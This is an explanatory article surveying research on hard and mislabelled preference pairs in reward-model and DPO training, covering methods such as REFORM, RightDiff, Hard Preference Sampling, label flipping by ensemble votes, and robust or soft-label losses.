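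They tested REFORM on two datasets about helpfulness and safety. A language model altered the preferred test responses by padding them, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling them. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less for REFORM's reward models than for ordinary ones or ones trained with RRM's added examples, although REFORM did slightly worse on capitalization. REFORM also needed much less data, making the training sets only 10% larger, while RRM made them eight times their original size.

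The test resembles the training material, though. The failures the search found include misspelled words, odd capitals and rambling text. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or about 3 and 9 fewer correct out of 512 pairs each. Policies trained with the new reward model were about as readable as before and slightly less harmful.

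Some of the "failures" REFORM finds may also be reasonable judgments. One prompt asks what to put in somebody's shampoo bottle as a prank, and REFORM's new "good" response is a garbled refusal full of spelling mistakes. The reward model scored this below a suggestion to use dirt or cat litter, which REFORM counts as a failure.

The results depend heavily on how developers add the hard pairs. When Pathmanathan and Huang trained the finished reward model further on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised accuracy only to 52.3%.

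In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a policy to write poor responses that a reward model scores highly. They then add these responses to the reward model's training data. They report that policies trained with the improved reward model learn more stably.

A developer can also make hard negatives without generating new text with a model. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that score a solution one step at a time. It creates negatives by moving later steps of a solution too early, such as placing the final root of a quadratic equation before the simplifications that lead to it. The step may be true, but it doesn't follow from what has been written so far. Adding these negatives increased the number of training pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 with no extra human labels.

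### Which side should be hard?

Most of these experiments add hard pairs to a dataset, which changes both its size and its difficulty. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* varies only the difficulty, but it trains embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, rather than reward models. The training aims to give two opinions similar lists if the same person would endorse both.

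Each training example is still a comparison, made up of an original opinion, a text that agrees with it and a text that disagrees. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with similarity to the original in place of a reward score. GPT-4o wrote an easy and a hard version of both texts for each of 2,000 opinions. In the easy versions, the agreeing text nearly copies the original and the disagreeing text uses different words. In the hard versions, the disagreeing text is the near copy and the agreeing text uses different words.

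| Agreeing text | Disagreeing text | Word overlap with the original | Accuracy on real opinions | Accuracy on hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard | 0.12 and 0.70 | 68.5% | 79.9% |
| Easy | Hard | 0.91 and 0.70 | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Hard | Easy | 0.12 and 0.12 | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Easy | Easy | 0.91 and 0.12 | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| No training | No training | – | 65.2% | 48.3% |

The real opinions come from 11 datasets in which people voted on or rated statements written by each other or by AI. Training worked best when both the agreeing and disagreeing texts were hard, which meant the wording pointed to the wrong answer. Making only the disagreeing text hard helped more than making only the agreeing text hard. When both were easy, the model could find the right answer from the wording alone, and it did slightly worse on real opinions than with no training.

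Training with both sides hard raised accuracy by 31.6 points on the hard examples, which came from the same rewriting method as the training data, but by only 3.3 points on real opinions. Training on the easy data alone raised accuracy on the hard examples by 22.8 points.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the easy examples, because all four versions used training settings chosen for hard ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers chose the best settings for examples where wording and stance went together. The resulting model reached 67.0% on real opinions, compared with 68.6% for the main model trained on hard examples, so the advantage of hard examples in this fairer comparison was about 1.6 points.

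The paper also proves why such examples can help. If the wording favors the wrong text on average when the stance is held fixed, giving wording less than its full weight lowers the loss. But the best weight may be below zero, in which case the model would treat similar wording as a sign of disagreement. To avoid this overcorrection, which is also a danger in OffsetBias, the researchers stop after 46 training steps instead of continuing until the loss levels off.

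### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A label indicates only which response won, so a model can give the right verdict on a hard pair without detecting the error. *RightDiff* tested this with judge models. A RightDiff judge lists the differences between two responses and marks each one as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria and applies them to reach a verdict.

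The judge first learned from 50,000 examples written by a larger model. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on the 5,000 boundary pairs, which it had judged correctly only some of the time. This kind of reinforcement learning compares eight attempts at the same pair and favors those with above-average rewards. If the reward depends only on the verdict and all eight verdicts are the same, the judge learns nothing from the comparison. This happens about two-thirds of the time for a pair that the judge gets right 95% of the time, but less than 1% of the time for a pair that it gets right half the time.

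RightDiff's reward also depends on the differences that the judge lists:

$$R = R_{\text{out}} \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum s$$

Here, $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $K$ is the number of differences on a reference list, and each $s$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well one of the judge's points matches an item on that list. The larger model wrote the reference lists, and another model matches the judge's points to them.

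Suppose the reference list for the two Moon answers has one item, the wrong period of 27.3 days. A judge that rejects the answer for this reason gets a reward of 1, while one that rejects it for being "less clear" gets 0, even though its verdict is correct. To discourage padding, each point can match only one item on the list, and only the judge's first $K$ points count.

The table compares different rewards for the 8-billion-parameter judge. The last column shows how often the judge reached the right verdict without evidence that matched the reference list.

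| Second stage of training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right for the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Rewards for verdict and differences added together | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% |
| Full reward, but no limit on the number of points | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% |
| Full reward, but one point can match several items | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% |
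| Full reward | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

When the reward depended only on the verdict, training on these hard pairs raised the RewardBench score but lowered the score on RM-Bench, where style often favors the wrong answer. The share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons almost doubled. So selecting hard pairs didn't stop the judge from learning shortcuts. Because the full reward gave better results with the same pairs, the improvement came from the reward, not the selection.

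The last column favors RightDiff, because the full reward trains the judge to match such lists. RM-Bench is a more independent check. On held-out HelpSteer3 pairs where the human annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1% with the verdict-only reward and to 77.7% with the full reward. HelpSteer3 also supplied some of the training pairs. The method doesn't transfer directly to an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number, with no reasons to check.

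### Giving hard responses more weight

Hard Preference Sampling, or HPS, builds hardness into the training loss for policies. Zou and colleagues designed it for prompts with one chosen response and several rejected ones. An existing reward model scores the rejected responses, and each gets a weight

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\gamma \hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma \hat r_j}},$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the response's score and $\gamma$ controls how much the weights depend on the scores. Suppose the reward model gives the wrong-number answer about the Moon 2 points, the eclipse answer 0 and the knife answer −2. The weights are then:

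| $\gamma$ | Wrong number | Eclipse | Knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+N\sum_i q_i e^{r_i}},$$

where $N$ is the number of rejected responses, and $r_c$ and $r_i$ are the scores that the policy itself gives the chosen and rejected responses, defined as in DPO. With a single rejected response, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. In practice, HPS saves time by sampling one rejected response per prompt according to the weights. During training, $\gamma$ rises from −5 to 5, so the policy sees mostly knife answers at first and mostly wrong-number answers by the end.

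Zou and colleagues generated 100 responses per prompt to have enough to choose from. They compared HPS with ordinary DPO, which pairs the best response with the worst. These are the results on HH-RLHF, except that the human ratings also cover prompts from a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF:

| Measure | DPO, best against worst | DPO with HPS |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the preferred answer (BLEU) | 0.230 | 0.232 |
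| Score from a separate reward model | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| Average margin | 0.349 | 2.723 |
| Human rating from 1 to 5 | 3.82 | 3.93 |

HPS greatly increased the margin but hardly changed the reward model's score for the policy's answers. Zou and colleagues interpret a wider margin as a sign of fewer harmful responses, but the margin measures how the policy's probabilities for existing responses have changed, not the quality of what it writes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the margin was negative both with HPS (−5.36) and without it (−5.44), which means that both policies had shifted probability toward the rejected responses relative to the starting model.

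Human raters slightly favored HPS, but on only 30 prompts. The difference was larger when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the answers. On HH-RLHF, it chose the HPS policy's answer 58.7% of the time and the ordinary policy's 13.6%, with ties for the rest. The judge's results therefore conflict with the reward model's scores on whether the answers improved.

Other results for policies are mixed too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a model to write plausible reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, and reports more robust gains from these rejected responses than from obviously wrong ones. But *DA-DPO* (2026), which studies models that take images as input, found that discarding the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs helped little, because it also made the data less varied. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) got better policies from easy pairs than from hard ones when it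 used ordinary DPO.

### Do the gains carry over?

The clearest gains on tests unlike those the hard pairs were designed for come from OffsetBias, whose erroneous pairs helped a judge model agree with people on MT-Bench. Its off-topic pairs added little on MT-Bench, and off-topic pairs also added little in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Hard examples also helped embedding models on real opinions, but only by a few points.

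The evidence is thinner for reward models that output scores. The OffsetBias reward model improved by 4.2 points on RewardBench's Reasoning section. It also did best on Frick and colleagues' programming pairs, but losing a preference for longer answers would have helped it there. REFORM made reward models more resistant to altered text but no better at judging ordinary pairs. A developer who adds hard pairs can therefore expect a reward model to make fewer of the mistakes those pairs target, but would need to test separately whether it also judges ordinary answers better.

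## When is a hard pair only an ambiguous or mislabelled one?

A reward model can disagree with a label because either the model or the label is wrong. Selecting hard pairs by looking for such disagreements captures both cases, and so raises the share of wrong labels among the pairs kept.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, 50 of them mislabelled, and a reward model identifies the truly better response 90% of the time, whether or not the label is correct.

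| Label | Pairs | Model disagrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 950 | 95 |
| Wrong | 50 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 |

Of the 140 labels the model disagrees with, 45 (32%) are wrong, compared with 5% in the whole dataset. This share would be higher with a more accurate model. At 95% accuracy, the model would disagree with about 95 labels, and half of those would be wrong.

### What wrong labels do to tests and training

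In a hard test set where 30% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 70%. A model that is right 80% of the time scores 62%, with 56 points from the correct labels and 6 from wrong labels that happen to match its mistakes. The true gap of 20 points between the two models shrinks to 8. A score well above 70% on this test would be a bad sign, because the model would have to share the annotators' mistakes.

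In training, a pair's weight grows as its margin falls. A wrongly labelled pair at a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.95, about 20 times the weight of a correctly labelled pair at +3 (0.05). If a reward model scores every truly better response 3 points higher, the 50 wrongly labelled pairs in the example account for just over half of the total weight. In a set with 30% wrong labels, the wrongly labelled pairs account for about 90%.

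If wrong labels can't be distinguished from correct ones, the model learns smaller margins. With 30% wrong labels, the loss is lowest when the chosen response has a 70% chance of winning, a margin of only 0.85. A large network can also learn individual wrong labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorize such errors, and estimates that public datasets contain substantial noise whatever the source of the labels.

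### Ten reward models vote on the labels

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find the wrong labels. They had reason to expect many, because Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the company's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If both groups' labels had the same independent chance of being wrong, about one in four would be wrong, though some of the disagreement surely came from pairs with no right answer.

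The team trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged the ten margins for every pair. For about 25% of the pairs the average was below zero, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. Three of the paper's examples show the range:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of sensible advice | −5.86 |
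| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.003 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Claims to give the address | 9.16 |

To check the method, the team sorted held-out pairs by average margin into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 16.4% of pairs in the group with the lowest margins, 54.4% in a group with margins near zero and 95.6% in the group with the highest margins.

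They then divided the training data into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. On held-out pairs, the models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths made them useful for training. The highest tenth didn't produce the best model, apparently because its pairs were so easy that the model learned surface patterns.

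Flipping labels also improved the policy, but only on harmful prompts. The team flipped the lowest 10% of labels and trained a policy with the resulting reward model. GPT-4 Turbo preferred this policy's answers on 66% of harmful prompts and the ordinary policy's on 10%. On prompts that asked for help, each policy won 20%.

The corrected reward models scored slightly worse than the uncorrected one on the original held-out labels, because the uncorrected model had learned the same noise that those labels contain. A developer who tested only on those labels would therefore have kept the worse model.

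The vote can fail on hard negatives because all ten models learned from the same data and can pick up the same misleading cue. Ten models that reward polish would give negative margins to many of LLMBar's pairs, and flipping those pairs would make correct labels wrong. GPT-4 isn't a fully independent check either, since it also got some of those pairs wrong.

### Studies that found hard pairs harmful

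Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also used HH-RLHF. They trained a first reward model, measured the absolute gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and dropped the pairs with the smallest gaps. They then trained a new reward model on the rest and used it to train a policy with PPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's chosen response, with each method using the share of data that worked best for it.

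| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The new reward models were about as accurate as the old ones on held-out pairs, but they gave wider margins. When Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest gaps instead, accuracy fell below 50%. They also had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. Its judgments matched the original label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest.

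In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split the data in half, trained a policy with DPO on each half and measured its loss on the other. They did this three times and averaged each pair's losses, all from models that hadn't seen it. They counted the pairs with the highest average loss as difficult, dropped the hardest half of the UltraFeedback dataset, and trained with DPO on the rest from easy to hard. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B.

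They argue that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity and aren't mainly mislabeled. Their evidence includes an experiment with three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on a small, carefully selected dataset. Training on the easiest 64% of the data worked best for the 3-billion-parameter model, while the 14-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 81%. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of the same dataset didn't help.

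That flipping experiment only shows that most of those labels weren't wrong. If 30% had been wrong, flipping them all would have left 70% wrong. In a more informative test, the team flipped only the UltraFeedback labels that conflicted with scores from the reward model ArmoRM, and the win rate rose by less than 1 point. ArmoRM can miss errors, but this suggests that wrong labels explain only part of the harm. Different policies also learned the pairs in much the same order, which would happen whether the pairs learned late were difficult or mislabeled.

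Longer responses may also account for part of the gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors them. In a later comparison on Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* found that the method raised the ordinary win rate from 16.8% to 30.4% but lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 9.4% to 8.9%.

### How bad should the rejected response be?

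In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) also trained policies with DPO, but they chose the pairs themselves. For each prompt, they sampled 200 answers from the policy and scored them with ArmoRM. They picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the average and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers make 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained four language models on each.

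The best results usually came from a chosen response two standard deviations above the average and a rejected one two below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pairing gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the average, the win rate was 34.6%.

A rejected response in that position scores higher than about 84% of the samples, so training pushes the policy away from an answer that was probably good. The label is also less reliable, because it comes from ArmoRM's scores, and a small error can reverse the order of two close scores. The result is a reason to be wary of near-ties between good answers, but it is only weak evidence about responses with a serious hidden error, such as the wrong number in the Moon answer.

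### Using hard pairs without the comparison

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* measures a pair's difficulty by the gap between the ratings a language model gave the two responses. It uses DPO for easy pairs. For the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with a gap below half a point, it trains the policy to imitate the chosen response without using the rejected one.

The method aims to avoid a known problem with DPO, which can lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar. It raised the length-adjusted win rate for Llama 3 8B from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but lowered the win rate on another test, Arena-Hard, from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method works only for the closest pairs. Raising the threshold to a 1.5-point gap, which covers about half of the data, reduced the length-adjusted win rate to 3.8%.

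Imitation works even if the label is arbitrary, since either of two equally good answers is worth imitating. The experiment therefore shows that the chosen responses in close pairs are useful, but it doesn't show that the comparisons are. The result doesn't carry over to reward models, which need the comparisons for training.

### The opposite result

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* found that the hardest tenth of a dataset could do about as well as all of it. Qi, Xu and Jin measured difficulty with a separate policy that had already gone through DPO, and they kept the pairs with the lowest margins, including negative ones. They trained both reward models and policies. These are the reward models' RewardBench scores:

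| Training data | Chat Hard: all pairs | Chat Hard: hardest tenth | Reasoning: all pairs | Reasoning: hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 60.4% | 63.4% | 56.2% | 55.3% |
| Skywork | 68.9% | 77.9% | 83.5% | 61.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 60.3% | 64.3% | 70.6% | 69.0% |
| RLHFlow | 71.3% | 71.0% | 77.2% | 69.9% |

On all four datasets, the hardest tenth gave an overall score 1.3 to 4.0 points higher than a random tenth. Compared with the full data, the hardest tenth usually raised the Chat Hard score and always lowered the Reasoning score. The large gain with Skywork may come from its OffsetBias pairs. If the selection picked many of them, it found hard pairs with mostly correct labels. Policies trained on the hardest tenth matched those trained on the full data on two datasets and beat them by 1.1 and 2.4 points on the other two.

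### Why the studies disagree

Their measures of difficulty treat the same pair differently. Take the pair about studying for a test, which ten reward models had backwards by almost 6 points:

| Study | What it trains | Measure of difficulty | What its method would do with that pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reward model, then policy | Average margin of ten reward models | Flip or soften the label |
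| Lin and colleagues | Reward model, then policy | Absolute gap from one reward model | Keep it, because the gap is large |
| Gao and colleagues | Policy | Loss under policies trained on other pairs | Drop it as too difficult |
| Xiao and colleagues | Policy | Distance between reward-model scores | Choose the better-scored answer |
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Policy | Gap between a language model's ratings | Choose the better-rated answer |
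| *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* | Reward model and policy | Margin under a separate policy | Keep it as one of the most useful |

This assumes that each study's models would also score the paragraph of advice clearly higher. Hard pairs also differ by source. In HH-RLHF, both responses usually came from similar models and crowdworkers chose between them, so many hard pairs are ties or mistakes. Skywork's hard pairs include deliberately inserted errors.

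Gao's team improved policies by dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback, while Qi, Xu and Jin lost almost no performance by keeping only its hardest tenth. Both teams used DPO, but they measured difficulty with different models and started from different policies. Applying both difficulty measures to the same starting policy would show which of these differences matters.

### Checking that the label is right

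Developers can check a label without relying on a model's margin, most directly by constructing the pair so that they know the fault in advance. This method misses edits that fail to make the response worse, such as changing "29.5 days" to "once a month". *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* estimated how much such failures matter by swapping the labels on some of its hard training examples. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy on hard test examples from 80.0% to 77.1%, and swapping 30% lowered it to 64.1%. Accuracy on real opinions fell only from 68.6% to 67.8% with 30% swapped. However, these were embedding models, and the researchers stopped training early, which limits memorization.

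A program can check some constraints with certainty, but it can't check anything else. If the prompt asks for two sentences about the Moon's phases, a program that counts sentences would rank a two-sentence answer with the wrong number of days above a factually correct three-sentence answer.

Keeping only the pairs that judges agree on removes the mistakes they don't share. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 82% of pairs, and about 1% of those labels are wrong. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair and 10% of the labels are wrong. Asking one judge 12 times, as Lin's team did, measures its consistency but can't reveal a mistake it makes every time.

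Experts can catch errors that models share, but only within their field, and they usually check a sample rather than every pair. If 5% of the labels in a large dataset are wrong, a random sample of 60 pairs will contain no wrong labels about one time in 20. On questions of taste, experts' answers may be no more correct than the original annotators'.

### Soft labels and ties

Developers can also keep uncertain labels but reduce their influence. Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, widening a margin beyond log 9, or about 2.2, no longer lowers the loss. But a wrong label at a margin of −3 keeps about 90% of its weight, so smoothing mainly limits overconfidence. Gao's team tried it on all of their UltraFeedback pairs and found almost no benefit. Wang's team applied it only to pairs with a negative average margin, added a term that favors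 wider margins on clear pairs, and got better policies.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stronger correction, robust DPO, which assumes that every label has the same known chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(m) - \epsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\epsilon},$$

where $L(m)$ is the ordinary loss. Averaged over random label errors, this equals the loss on correct labels. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a wrong label at −3 has about 6 times the weight of a correct one at +3, instead of 20 times. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the formula divides by zero, because the labels carry no information. The assumption of a single rate fails for hard pairs. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the rate is 5% overall but 32% among the pairs the model disagrees with.

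Rating how much better one response is than the other avoids that assumption. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on such ratings are less confident on subtle pairs and make far fewer mistakes with large margins. A rating can still be wrong if an annotator overlooks a serious error in the worse response and marks the other "slightly better".

A tie label suits two equally good answers, like the correct ones in RewardBench 2's Ties subset. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the policy being trained to estimate whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie. It compares each pair's margin with the recent average and uses the result to weight three losses: the ordinary one, one with the label flipped, and one that favors a margin of zero. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, policies trained this way beat ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on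 average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

The weights are only a rough guide to which labels are wrong. After the team reversed 20% of the labels, a reversed pair got a higher "reversed" weight than an unreversed one about 73% of the time. Ties were harder to detect. On a dataset with several annotators per pair, the average tie weight was 0.081 when the annotators were unanimous and 0.100 when most called the pair a tie.

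Comparing a pair's margin with the average is risky for hard negatives. Suppose the average margin is 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the policy correctly prefers the Moon answer with the right number by 0.5. That margin is 1.5 standard deviations below average, so the method may treat the label as reversed and push the policy toward the wrong number. Cho and colleagues limit such errors by starting with ordinary DPO and correcting only when one weight clearly dominates, but they acknowledge that a policy's early mistakes can reinforce themselves.

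| Defense | Errors it misses |
|---|---|
| Known flaw | Edits that didn't make the response worse; errors in the chosen response |
| Program | Any fault outside the constraint |
| Agreement between judges | Mistakes the judges share |
| Expert review | Errors outside the expert's field or the sample |
| Soft labels | Wrong labels that look certain, if the softening depends on annotators' ratings |
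| Ties | Real but subtle faults that look like ties |

A model's disagreement is still useful for deciding which labels to check. Here are four things a developer could do with the 140 suspicious pairs from the first example, assuming that a careful check always finds the right answer:

| Action | Wrong labels left | Correctly labeled hard pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 50 of 1,000 | 95 |
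| Drop them all | 5 of 860 | 0 |
| Flip them all | 100 of 1,000 | 0 |
| Check each one and correct the label if needed | 5 of 1,000 | 95 |

Dropping the pairs leaves the cleanest labels for no extra work, but it also discards every correctly labeled pair that the model got wrong. Checking 140 pairs keeps the correctly labeled ones and takes about a seventh of the work of checking the whole dataset.
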